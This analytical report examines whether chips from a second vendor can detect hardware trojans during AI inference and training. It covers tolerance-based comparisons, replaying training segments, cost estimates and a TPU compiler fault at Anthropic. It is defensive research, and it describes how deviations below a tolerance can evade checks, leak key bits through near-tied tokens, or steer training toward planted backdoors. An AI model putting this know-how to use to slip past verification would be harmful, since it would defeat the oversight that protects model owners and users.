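The size of a difference in an intermediate tensor is a poor guide to the damage it can do. In *The Blind Spots of Detection*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that carefully chosen deviations no larger than the normal variation between an A100 and an H100 cut three models' task success rates from 71–98% to about 3%, while random deviations of the same size did no harm. TAO's check accepted 52% of the attacked runs for one model and less than 5% for the other two. DiFR's fingerprints flagged about 99% of the attacked runs for all three models but never identified the machine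 responsible.

The two studies probably disagree partly because Shi and colleagues used bfloat16, in which the outputs of trojan-free chips differ more. Their attacker also had a whole computer to choose the deviations. A small circuit hidden in a chip could hardly do the same calculations for each new prompt, so the result shows what is possible in principle, not what a known trojan can do.

The attack also shows why a buyer should not rely on comparing intermediate tensors alone. A second chip that runs the whole model on the user's original prompt does not receive the first chip's altered numbers. If those numbers lead to a different answer, the second chip will usually give that answer a much lower score, and the comparator will detect a large gap at the output. A trojan that also stays within the tolerance at the output can only choose between tokens that were already nearly tied.

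That limits the harm from any one reply, because healthy chips could have produced the same choices, but it does not make the trojan harmless. If a trojan could choose freely between two tokens at 2% of positions, it would have ten choices in a 500-token reply, enough to leak ten bits of secret data. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 26 replies. In a system that approves loans or flags suspicious payments, a trojan could also decide every borderline case in the attacker's favor.

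A buyer can look for such patterns by recording near-ties instead of discarding them. Healthy chips may have a slight bias in one direction because of how they round, but a bias that appears only for certain customers or topics would be suspicious. Small errors are a greater concern in training, where they can build up over many steps.

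## Can a training run be checked on a second vendor's chips?

A second vendor's chips can check a training run, but only in short pieces. In each training step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model and calculate the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. A program called the optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. The next step starts from the adjusted weights, so a rounding difference in one step affects all later ones.

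### Why two sound runs end with different weights

Comparing the final weights of two complete runs does not work, because even the smallest difference can grow during training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing a single weight in one of two otherwise identical runs, by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, caused about as much variation in the finished models as other sources of randomness, such as a different random seed.

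*A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022) isolates the effect of rounding errors on training. With every random seed fixed, three repeated runs had the same accuracy throughout training. When rounding errors were the only change, the runs diverged.

Training is most sensitive to small changes early on. According to *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), changing a single weight early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, while the same change later does not. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern for an early change of 10⁻⁷.

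*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) measured how far training runs diverge on different Nvidia GPUs. With the same software, data order and seed, the distance between the final weights averaged 1.1, which is enough to rule out an exact comparison. When the data order was changed instead of the GPU, the distance averaged 133. The 2021 experiment suggests that tiny changes have a larger effect, so the size of the divergence probably depends on the model and the length of training.

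Two training runs can produce different weights but equally good models. The developers of Ling 2.0, a family of language models, trained the same model separately on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and on other, unnamed GPUs. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the difference between the runs in loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, fluctuated around zero and averaged within one-thousandth of it.

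However, a matching loss or accuracy is weak evidence that nobody tampered with a run. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to change a model's predictions for ten chosen inputs by manipulating 100 steps of a 10,000-step training schedule for each input. They succeeded every time on both an image classifier and a language model. The manipulated image classifier's accuracy was 93.06%, compared with 93.14% after normal training.

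### Checking one piece at a time

The practical alternative is to restart both vendors' chips from the same point and compare them before small differences have time to grow:

1. The main chips save the weights, the optimizer's stored values, the position in the data, the random seeds and settings such as the learning rate.
2. They train for one step or a short segment and save the result.
3. A trusted computer then decides at random whether to check that piece. The main chips have already finished it, so a trojan cannot behave well only when someone is checking.
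4. The second vendor's chips load the saved starting state and repeat the same work on the same data.
5. The comparator checks whether the gradients or weight updates agree within a tolerance.
6. If they agree, training continues. If they don't, the company investigates and resumes from an earlier state that it trusts.

Saving the random seed may not be enough to reproduce the same random numbers on a different chip. Srivastava and colleagues found that PyTorch's random-number function gave identical results on several GPU types only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. With one more number, the oldest GPU's list differed from the others. They solved this by generating long lists in shorter pieces.

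The sixth step is harder than it sounds, because a successful check only shows that a piece is correct given its starting state. If a trojan corrupts step 400 and nobody checks that step, a check of step 900 starts from the corrupted weights and may find nothing wrong. A company that catches a trojan at step 900 therefore cannot assume that its most recent saved state is clean. It has to replay the unchecked pieces since the last state it trusts, or restart from the beginning. The pieces can run in any order because each has its own saved starting state, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes dividing such checks among several machines.

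Someone could also alter the weights between two steps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that guards against this by recording a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, so that each step has to start with the weights the previous one produced. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system increased running time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. It also replays random steps and requires an exact match. Another vendor's chips would usually fail that test because they round differently, while chips of the same make could repeat a trojan's error and pass. The fingerprints would still be useful alongside a comparison that allows for rounding differences.

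### Telling rounding from tampering

Su and colleagues ran the most relevant test of such a comparison, using nine types of Nvidia GPU and one from AMD, the MI300X. The checker replays a segment and gets weights slightly different from the trainer's. It then calculates a gradient from each set of weights, on the same chip with the same data, and compares the two gradients.

Like TAO, the system compares the whole spread of differences. Su and colleagues set the limits by running honest training on the different GPUs and, for the attack tests, tripling the largest differences they found. Before tripling, at most 0.43% of honest steps exceeded either type of limit. When they reused the tripled limits for other datasets, settings and GPUs, the highest false-alarm rate was 1.1%.

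The system caught every segment in which the trainer skipped a tenth of the batch, reused an old gradient, secretly lowered the precision or altered the data. A trojan might not do any of these things, but they are fairly subtle changes, and they typically produced differences at least hundreds of times larger than the limits.

Checking only a single overall distance between weights was much less reliable. With segments of 2,000 steps, an attacker could change all the chosen predictions of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, while staying within the distance limit. The same attacker changed none under the gradient limits.

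These results come mostly from training one layer or a small part of a model. Nine of the ten GPUs were Nvidia's, so the results are stronger evidence about differences among Nvidia's GPUs than about differences between vendors. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimizer's stored values, which a trojan could corrupt as easily as a gradient.

### What it would take for an 8-billion-parameter model

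Suppose a company trains a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 steps on 1,000 accelerators. It stores the parameters as 32-bit numbers and uses Adam, a common optimizer that keeps two more numbers for each parameter. If these are also 32-bit, a saved state takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 96 gigabytes in total.

The company could save the training state every 1,000 steps and replay 5 of the resulting 100 segments. Or it could check 5% of individual steps, keeping each starting state only until its check finishes. The table is based on the assumptions that the second vendor's chips are as fast as the main ones, that up to ten single-step checks wait at a time, and that any corruption is large enough to detect.

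| | Five segments of 1,000 steps | 5,000 single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 9.6 terabytes | About 1 terabyte |
| Data sent to the second vendor's chips | About 1 terabyte | About 640 terabytes |
| Extra accelerators | About 50 | About 50 |
| Chance of catching 100 scattered bad steps | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Chance of catching 100 bad steps in a row, within one segment | 5% | 99.4% |

Checking single steps works better against an attacker who concentrates the damage in one part of the run. It requires much more data transfer, but 640 terabytes over a 30-day run averages only about 2 gigabits a second. Checking could take at least ten times as many extra accelerators if the second vendor's chips had to avoid their matrix units to get closer agreement.

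In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a small system in which an Nvidia GPU calculates gradients and a protected area of an AMD server processor repeats a random 10% of the steps to check them. The system is designed for differentially private training, which adds noise to gradients to protect the people whose data the model learns from. Most checks ran in the background, so the system lengthened the fine-tuning of small language models by only 4.4% to 14.9%. Running everything in the protected area would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long as using the GPU alone.

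This method already compares two vendors' hardware, although the researchers built it to catch a dishonest company rather than a trojan. The overhead would be harder to keep down for a large model, because a server processor would fall further behind thousands of accelerators.

### Making two training runs match exactly

A company can compare two runs without a tolerance if it forces both to round the same way. Srivastava and colleagues did this for a trainer and an auditor with different GPUs. Both calculate in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most differences. The two GPUs can still round a value in opposite directions if it is close to the point where rounding changes direction.

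Suppose the trainer and the auditor both round to whole numbers. The trainer calculates 2.5001 and rounds up to 3, while the auditor calculates 2.4999 and rounds down to 2. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records "up" and the auditor copies it. But if the trainer has 2.9999 and the auditor has 3.0001, copying "up" would give the auditor 4 instead of 3. The trainer therefore records a direction only when its value is far enough from the rounded result to avoid this error.

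The method produced identical weights for every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. The team trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding records took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 100 for ResNet-50, although the auditor needed to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step.

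Nobody appears to have tested the method across vendors. It depends on 64-bit arithmetic, which is slow on most AI chips, so a company that normally trains in 16-bit formats would see a greater slowdown. A trojan could also falsify the rounding records, but this would only let it choose which way to round values that were already nearly halfway between two options. Srivastava and colleagues think this is too little control to plant a chosen backdoor, but they leave the question for future work.

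Arun and colleagues designed Verde to settle disputes when two companies train the same model and get different results. Each company keeps a hash, or fingerprint, of every saved state. A referee finds the last state on which they agree, and the companies replay the next segment, saving more often, until they reach the first step where they differ. The referee then recomputes only the first operation in that step whose inputs match but whose outputs differ.

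With 20 saved states at each stage, each company repeats less than 6% of the run, and the 8-billion-parameter model above would need about 1.9 terabytes of storage. With 100 saved states, each company repeats less than 1.1%, and storage rises to about 9.6 terabytes. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model, so a slow but trusted machine could act as the referee.

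Unlike an ordinary comparison of two chips, Verde can identify the faulty one, as long as the other is sound. But it requires sound chips to produce results that match in every bit, which means accepting RepOps' slowdown. The slowdown can be larger for small models. Training DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, took 312% longer than usual on an A100. Repeating the whole run at a second company also at least doubles the total computation.

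### Why mixing vendors in one run is not redundancy

Training on two vendors' chips at once usually doesn't provide this protection, because the chips divide the work instead of repeating it. In data parallelism, each chip processes different examples, and the system averages their gradients.

Suppose eight chips calculate gradients for one weight, and the correct average is 0.2. If a trojan adds 0.8 to one chip's value, the average becomes 0.3, and all eight chips use it to update the weight. No other chip has processed the same examples, so there is no second result to compare with the bad one. Robust averaging can discard extreme values, but correct gradients also differ between examples, so it may miss a moderate error. Mixing vendors in this way gives an attacker more options, since a trojan in either vendor's chips can corrupt the model.

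Dividing the model by layers has the same weakness. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) put 15 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AMD's MI325X and 17 on Nvidia's H200. The loss curves closely matched those from single-vendor training over 500 steps. The mixed system reached 98% of the all-Nvidia system's throughput, presumably per GPU, because the mixed system had twice as many GPUs. The experiment shows that the two vendors' chips can train a model together, but no layer ran on both.

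Getting different vendors' chips to work together takes effort. Nvidia and AMD each optimize their communication software for their own chips, and *HetCCL* (2026) proposes a shared library to solve this. In *MemX*, Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) found that dividing layers poorly between two vendors' chips wasted about 65% of their combined computing power and left the pair slower than either vendor's chips alone.

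A mixed cluster could still provide some redundancy. At randomly chosen steps, the company could send the same examples to one chip from each vendor and compare their gradients before averaging them. Both chips would need to hold the same layers, so this check would work with Hu and colleagues' arrangement only if some layers were loaded onto both vendors' chips.

### Could errors below the tolerance steer a model?

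Errors in the same direction are more dangerous than random ones. If each of 10,000 steps adds an error of one unit, random errors will typically add up to about 100 units, while errors in the same direction will add up to 10,000. This calculation leaves out how each error changes later steps, but it shows why a tolerance that is safe for one step may not be safe for a whole run.

Ge and colleagues found that gradient changes small enough to pass a check still move a model toward the attacker's goal. A change with 1% of the strength of the largest forged gradient their system would accept without a check moved the model about 1% as far. This held at all twelve points they tested in the training of two types of language model.

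For one of these models, RoBERTa, the widest tolerance was about 1.2% of a full-strength forgery. Over the longest run, of about 15,000 steps, errors at that limit could therefore equal roughly 180 full-strength forgeries, if their effects simply add together. That could be enough to help the attacker in this study, who wants to undo the loss of accuracy caused by the privacy noise. Fifty full-strength forgeries achieved little, but in one image-classification test, 120 raised accuracy from 72% to 85%.

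The system limits this buildup by adding the difference at each checked step to a running total, even when the difference is within the tolerance, and stopping the run when the total gets too high. It also counts how often a step needs the wider tolerance. For RoBERTa, these limits reduce the possible buildup from about 180 full-strength forgeries to 5.5, with at most a 5% chance that a run exceeds that amount and still passes. A company comparing two vendors' accelerators could use the same method, but would first have to measure the normal differences between them.

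Su and colleagues' results are more reassuring. At each of 100 steps, their attacker made the largest change that would pass the check, targeting the 100 predictions that were easiest to change, but none of them changed. For Qwen3-4B, the typical gap between the correct answer and the attacker's was about 70,000 times as large as the attack's effect over the 100 steps. If the effect kept growing at the same rate, closing that gap would take around 7 million steps, more than most training runs have.

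However, that estimate extrapolates from a 100-step experiment much further than the evidence supports. The experiment used 32-bit numbers, and 16-bit training would need wider limits. Early training can also magnify a tiny change, though not necessarily in a way an attacker can control. Predicting the effect of a particular change would probably require simulating much of the run, which a small circuit in a chip could not do. An attacker who only wanted to make the model worse would have an easier task.

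No published experiment appears to have trained a large model from start to finish while a trojan kept every error below a tolerance set for two vendors' chips. It is therefore unknown whether such a trojan could plant a useful backdoor or noticeably damage the model.

A company could look for a persistent bias by averaging the differences with their plus and minus signs intact. Suppose a trojan adds a bias one tenth as large as the typical rounding difference. Averaging 1,000 independent checks would shrink the random rounding differences to about 3% of their usual size, so the 10% bias would stand out. Healthy chips can also have a rounding bias, so the company would have to look for changes from the normal pattern.

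## What does a second vendor cost in money, engineering and new exposure?

Most of the cost of a second vendor is computing time. If a company repeats a fraction *f* of its work on the second vendor's chips, and each piece of work costs *r* times as much there as on the main chips, then

extra cost = *f* × *r* × current computing bill

If the two kinds of chip cost the same to use, *r* is 1. Repeating everything then doubles the bill, and repeating 1% adds 1%.

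### The price of repeating work

Anthropic disclosed its computing costs in October 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.286 billion. Repeating all the work at the same price would have cost another $8.945 billion, more than half of revenue, while repeating 1% would have cost about $89 million.

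Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A company that checked only its answers to customers would therefore pay much less than one that checked all its computation, but it would miss a trojan that corrupted the model during training.

The table applies the formula to Anthropic's half-year bill. The figures are slightly too high, because the bill also covers infrastructure that a checker would not need to duplicate.

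| Relative cost *r* | Repeating all work | Repeating 1% of all work | Repeating 1% of customer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4.5 billion | $45 million | Up to $15 million |
| 1 | $8.9 billion | $89 million | Up to $30 million |
| 2 | $17.9 billion | $179 million | Up to $60 million |
| 10 | $89 billion | $895 million | Up to $298 million |

A slow chip does not necessarily have a high *r*. If a chip does a fifth as much work as another in the same time but costs a fifth as much to run, *r* is 1.

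The method of checking can matter more than the choice of chip. Karvonen and colleagues estimated that checking a finished reply is often several times as fast as writing it. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output for its Fable 5.2 model. Prices are not costs, but a fivefold difference suggests that reading costs much less than writing. For long replies to short questions, *r* could therefore be well below 1. The saving is smaller when a customer submits a long document, because both chips have to read it. But *r* could be 10 or more if the second chip has to avoid its matrix units to get closer agreement.

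The cost also depends on how far ahead a company orders its chips. In an amended filing, Anthropic says that computing power under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under multi-year ones (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely for this reason. A company that rented a second vendor's chips at short notice would probably pay a similar premium.

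When chips are scarce, checking answers costs more than the computing bill, because a chip used for checking cannot serve customers. If Anthropic had more demand than it could meet and moved 1% of its serving capacity to checking, it could lose up to 1% of its revenue, or $163 million in the first half of 2026. That is more than five times what the same computing power cost.

These sums are growing quickly. Willison cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic took in $1.70 of revenue in the third quarter for every dollar it spent on computing power. Its revenue was about $17 billion, which implies that it spent about $10 billion on computing. Checking 1% of that computing at equal cost would now take about $100 million a quarter.

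### Moving a model to another chip

A company also has to get its model running on the second vendor's chips. A kernel written for an Nvidia GPU will not run on a TPU, so engineers have to rewrite the important kernels or find replacements. They have to work with a different compiler, which may rearrange calculations in unexpected ways. They also have to decide how to divide the model among many chips (sharding) and test whether the new version gives equivalent answers.

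Sharding, or splitting a model across chips, complicates even simple steps. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, Anthropic's account of faults in its service, McAllister (2025) explains that the company spreads each model across tens of chips. The chips must therefore exchange data to sort the candidates for the next token, and the fastest way to sort on a TPU differs from the fastest way on an ordinary processor.

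Some of the work concerns the cluster rather than the model. ZenML's *Scaling AI Training and Inference Infrastructure with GKE Dynamic Slicing on TPUs* describes software that Anthropic and Google developed together between 2024 and 2026 to manage groups of TPUs. The software cut the setup time for a group from 10–30 minutes to 20–60 seconds, and the recovery time after a failure from hours to 2–5 minutes. It would not help much on AMD's chips, which connect to each other differently.

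In a video for investors that Willison transcribed in November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown says that adding a chip platform once took dozens of engineers months of work. If 36 engineers work for six months and each costs the company $1 million a year, the work costs $18 million, about a fifth of what Anthropic would have spent on a 1% check in the first half of 2026. For a company with a computing bill of $20 million, a 1% check costs $200,000, and adding the platform would cost 90 times as much. Smaller companies can avoid most of this expense by using a popular open-weight model, because programs such as vLLM already run these models on several vendors' chips.

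The initial port now takes much less engineering work because of AI. Brown says that when Anthropic began using AMD's GPUs in 2026, its Mythos model got Claude running on them in three days with almost no human help. Claude wrote or converted nearly all the kernels.

Getting a model to run is easier than getting it to run fast, and Brown gives no speed for the finished port. On July 22, 2026, AMD announced an agreement to supply Anthropic with up to 2 gigawatts of its MI450 series GPUs. The companies also plan to use Claude to tune AI programs for AMD's chips and speed up the development of ROCm, AMD's software for programming its GPUs. They call this a multiyear collaboration, which suggests that much work remained after the three-day port.

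A port used only for checking can be less polished than one used to serve customers. If the second chip runs at half its potential speed, *r* doubles, and a 1% check adds 2% to the bill instead of 1%. A company that used the same software to serve half its customers would need far more extra chips. Three days of work by an AI model might therefore be enough to start checking, even if the resulting port is not good enough to serve customers.

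Verifying the new kernels is the greater difficulty, since standard tests can miss faults. A cross-vendor comparison can expose such a fault if it affects only one platform. But if one AI model writes the kernels for both platforms, it may make the same mistake in both, as Knight and Leveson's students did in their separate programs. AMD also plans to adopt Claude across its engineering and product development teams, so Claude could influence the chips as well as the software. A company that wants independent versions could have different AI models, or different people, write and review the kernels for each platform.

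Maintenance costs continue after the port. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic has to test every infrastructure change on all its platforms and configurations. It quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wonders whether the flexibility is worth the slower development and the effect on customers. His concern is reasonable, though Google both competes with Anthropic and sells it chips.

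Outside customers may also depend on the vendor for fixes. A customer who finds a fault in a closed compiler like Google's can avoid the feature that causes it, but only the vendor can fix the code.

A very large company could design its own chip instead of buying from a second vendor. A new advanced AI chip costs nearly $500 million to develop, according to industry sources who spoke to Reuters and are cited in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. That is far too much to spend on checking alone, but a company that develops its own chip to cut costs could also use it as a checker.

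### Fleets bought for supply and price

Several leading AI companies have already taken on most of these costs for other reasons. They buy from more than one vendor because no single vendor can deliver enough chips and because competition lowers prices. The table shows their main sources of accelerators and the size of each order, measured by the electricity the systems will use.

| Company | Main accelerators | Recent agreements |
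|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia and AMD GPUs | Up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium and up to 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs |
| OpenAI | Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and its own Jalapeño chip | 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs |
| Meta | Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and its own MTIA chips | 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs |
| Google | Its own TPUs, plus Nvidia GPUs for cloud customers | Supplies Anthropic under a cloud contract of about $121 billion |

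Anthropic has the most varied fleet. It already uses the MI355X, according to AMD's announcement, and the first gigawatt of newer chips should start arriving in the first half of 2027. Converge Digest (2026) lists the Amazon agreement and another that gives Anthropic all the available capacity of Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

OpenAI and Meta were due to start receiving their first gigawatt of AMD's MI450 chips in the second half of 2026, according to Wccftech and Channel Post MEA's *AMD and Meta Expanded Their Partnership to Deploy 6 Gigawatts*. Meta's is a custom version. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) also names Microsoft and Oracle among the companies taking its systems.

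Google depends most heavily on one design, as it trains and runs Gemini mainly on TPUs. It could check the TPUs against the Nvidia GPUs in its own data centers, so it wouldn't need a new supplier. It would need to port Gemini to the GPUs, or at least keep an existing port up to date.

Competition between vendors can save a company much more than a 1% check costs. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its computing fleet because it could threaten to buy TPUs. But OpenAI had not yet deployed any TPUs, so a company can get such a discount without having a second chip available for checking.

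Financial ties between vendors and customers are also getting closer. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's agreement gave it the right to buy up to about 10% of AMD, and that AMD plans to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. A vendor that owns part of its customer has less reason to sabotage it, but the stake does little to deter a rogue employee or an intelligence agency.

Chips from different vendors can check each other only if they run the same work and their results are compared. In AMD's announcement, Brown says diverse hardware lets Anthropic "map the right workloads to the right hardware". In that arrangement, each piece of work runs on one kind of chip, so a trojan in that chip can corrupt the answer, and there is no result from another vendor's chip to compare it with.

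Adding comparisons to such a fleet would be fairly easy. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* summarizes an interview in which Anthropic describes using Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs interchangeably and allocating work among them with its own software. Anthropic could send a random sample of requests to a second platform without any further porting. Repeating 1% of the work of 5 gigawatts of Trainium would take about 50 megawatts of AMD's chips, or 2.5% of the capacity in the AMD agreement, if both did the same amount of work per watt.

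### The fault in the TPU compiler

Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 show how a wrong result can persist in a diverse fleet. It was then running Claude on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, and held each version to what it calls strict equivalence standards. Three accidental faults overlapped and took weeks to diagnose, for reasons McAllister describes.

On August 5, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests among servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

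On August 25, a configuration error caused the TPU servers to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code contained obvious errors. Anthropic found the cause and reversed the change on September 2.

The compiler fault began at almost the same time and affected the step that chooses the next token. Before choosing, the software normally keeps only the most likely candidates, up to a combined probability of, say, 99%. To do this quickly, it uses an operation called top-k, which finds the *k* most likely tokens without sorting the whole vocabulary.

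Claude calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the part of the TPU that processed them is best suited to 32-bit numbers. The compiler was therefore allowed to switch some operations to 32 bits to save time, so two parts of the same program could identify different tokens as the most likely.

As a simplified example of how a token can disappear, suppose the best token has a score of 18.05. One operation works in 32 bits and records 18.05 as the highest score. A second operation keeps only tokens that score at least 18.05, but it works in 16 bits, where the nearest available number is 18. It therefore rounds the best token's score to 18 and discards the token.

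In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code for choosing tokens and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in their fast, approximate version of top-k. The approximation was supposed to make occasional mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but for some batch sizes and model settings it returned completely wrong results.

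The fault was hard to reproduce. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before and after it, or whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time. An investigator could easily mistake this behavior for a trojan with an unusual trigger, or mistake a trojan for an ordinary compiler fault.

InfoQ reports that the fault affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks. McAllister's dates put it at about ten days, from August 25 to September 4, when Anthropic reversed the change for that model. Anthropic reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12. It also did so for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault in that model.

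Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong token. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also overlapped, and users of different platforms reported different symptoms at different rates, which made the faults harder to diagnose.

Throughout this time, Anthropic also had Nvidia and Trainium chips, which the compiler fault could not affect because the compiler works only for TPUs. If it had repeated a sample of the TPUs' work on those chips, using the same random numbers to choose tokens, it would probably have found both TPU faults much sooner. When the TPU discards a correct token that has a 95% probability, the other chip will usually choose that token, and the difference will be too large for rounding to explain. After about 460 bad replies, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of including at least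 one of them. A service with millions of users could reach that number within hours, depending on how often the fault occurs.

The compiler fault affected the choice of token after the model had calculated its scores, so a comparator that checked only the scores could have missed it. The comparator would also have had to check the tokens the chips chose.

Anthropic switched to an exact version of top-k and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the servers that customers use, and better debugging tools. These changes should catch many faults, but McAllister does not mention routinely running the same request on two platforms and comparing the outputs.

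The episode supports both sides of the argument about diversity. Anthropic would not have had a TPU fault without TPUs, and the mix of platforms made the fault harder to diagnose. But a company that used only TPUs could have had the same fault in every answer, with no other kind of chip to check against. An operator that runs a mixed fleet without comparing results across platforms takes on the extra complexity and gets little of the protection.

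### More chips that can leak the weights

A second vendor makes secrecy worse, because both vendors' chips hold the model's weights and a trojan in either can leak them. If each vendor has a probability *p* of shipping compromised chips, and the vendors are independent, then

Pr[at least one of *k* vendors is compromised] = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The table uses *p* = 1%. The middle column is the risk of a leak, and the right-hand column is the risk that every chip in a comparison has a trojan.

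| Vendors | At least one compromised | All compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 3.94% | 0.000001% |

Adding a second vendor roughly doubles the risk to secrecy while making an undetected wrong answer a hundred times less likely. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a leak would do compared with wrong answers. Suppose a company would lose 100 units if its weights were stolen and 50 from a campaign of undetected wrong answers. With one vendor that has a 1% chance of each, the expected loss is 1.5 units. With two vendors it rises to 1.99 + 0.005, or about 2.0. If the loss from wrong answers were 500 units instead, adding the second vendor would reduce the expected loss from 6 to about 2.04. A company with open weights loses nothing if they leak, though it may still have customers' data to protect.

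If two vendors share suppliers, adding the second creates less extra risk of a leak but also helps detect fewer trojans. For example, if each vendor has a 1% chance of being compromised and there is a 0.5% chance that both are, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1.5%, compared with 1.99% if the compromises were independent.

For a company like Anthropic, which already runs its models on several vendors' chips, comparing the chips' answers adds little risk of leaking the weights, because the chips hold the weights either way. A company with one vendor would first have to put its weights on a second vendor's chips, which adds a new risk of a leak.

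If the second vendor's chips recheck only a 1% sample of the work, they receive 1% of the customers' questions but still need all the weights. Splitting a secret between chips protects cryptographic keys, but is much harder with a neural network.

Isolation is more promising because a machine that only checks answers does not need to communicate with customers or the internet. It can send its results to a trusted comparator, which reports to the rest of the system only whether the answers match. An 8-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format contains 128 billion bits. If a trojan could leak one bit through each of a million checks a day, leaking the whole model would take about 350 years. The attacker would also have to see the comparator's decisions, and many of the leaked bits would appear as false alarms.

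This protection has limits. At one bit per check, a 256-bit encryption key could leak in 256 checks, so the machine should not hold any keys. Someone with access to the building could remove a storage device or record radio signals from the chip. Firmware updates and technical support also create connections to the vendor, which the company would have to control closely. Even so, a second vendor's chips are much less dangerous as isolated checkers than as ordinary servers that answer customers.

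Porting creates another risk, because tuning a model for a new chip may require the vendor's engineers to learn how the model works. An attacker needs similar knowledge to choose a trigger for a trojan like HAMLOCK. The company can limit what the vendor learns by providing test programs with the model's structure but random weights, which should run at nearly the same speed as the model.

### When one vendor's chips stop working

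A second vendor can keep a service running if the first vendor's chips stop. China's dispute with Nvidia over the H20 chip shows why a buyer might worry about a shutdown. According to Fortune, the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, partly over fears of a remote off switch, and asked it to explain the "backdoor safety risks" and hand over relevant material.

Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) links the summons to proposals by some American lawmakers to include a tracking function in advanced chips for export. These proposals give foreign buyers a reason to worry about future models, though they are not evidence that existing chips have such a function.

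NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, denies the charge and argues against adding remote switches in future. It points out that hospitals, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars use the company's GPUs, so a hidden switch could endanger far more than AI services. NVIDIA also has a strong commercial reason to avoid one, because foreign customers would stop trusting its products. Neither a denial nor a commercial motive can prove that a chip has no hidden function, but the regulator has not publicly demonstrated one.

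If the US government required exporters to add a remote switch, the rule would probably apply to both Nvidia and AMD, so pairing their chips would do little to protect a buyer. A Chinese accelerator, such as Huawei's Ascend, would protect a Chinese buyer much better.

The second vendor's chips also need enough capacity to take over if the main chips stop. Suppose a company serves customers with 1,000 accelerators and uses 10 equally fast ones from another vendor to check 1% of the work. Those 10 could handle only 1% of the usual load. They might keep an emergency service running, but replacing the whole service would require about as many chips from the second vendor as from the first.

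If the company compares every answer, it also has to decide what to do when one vendor's chips fail. It can stop until they work again, but then a trojan in either vendor's chips can halt the service. With the 1% risk used above for each vendor, adding a second vendor raises the chance of such a trojan from 1% to 1.99%. Or the company can continue with the remaining chips and release unchecked answers, in which case the service stops completely only if both vendors' chips fail.

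If the company continues without checks when vendor B's chips are down, someone with a trojan in vendor A's chips could disable vendor B's, perhaps through an ordinary cyberattack, and then activate the trojan while nobody is comparing the answers. The company could reduce this risk by allowing only low-stakes work to continue and saving the inputs and answers to check when vendor B's chips are running again. For a decision that cannot be reversed, such as a large payment, it would be safer to wait.
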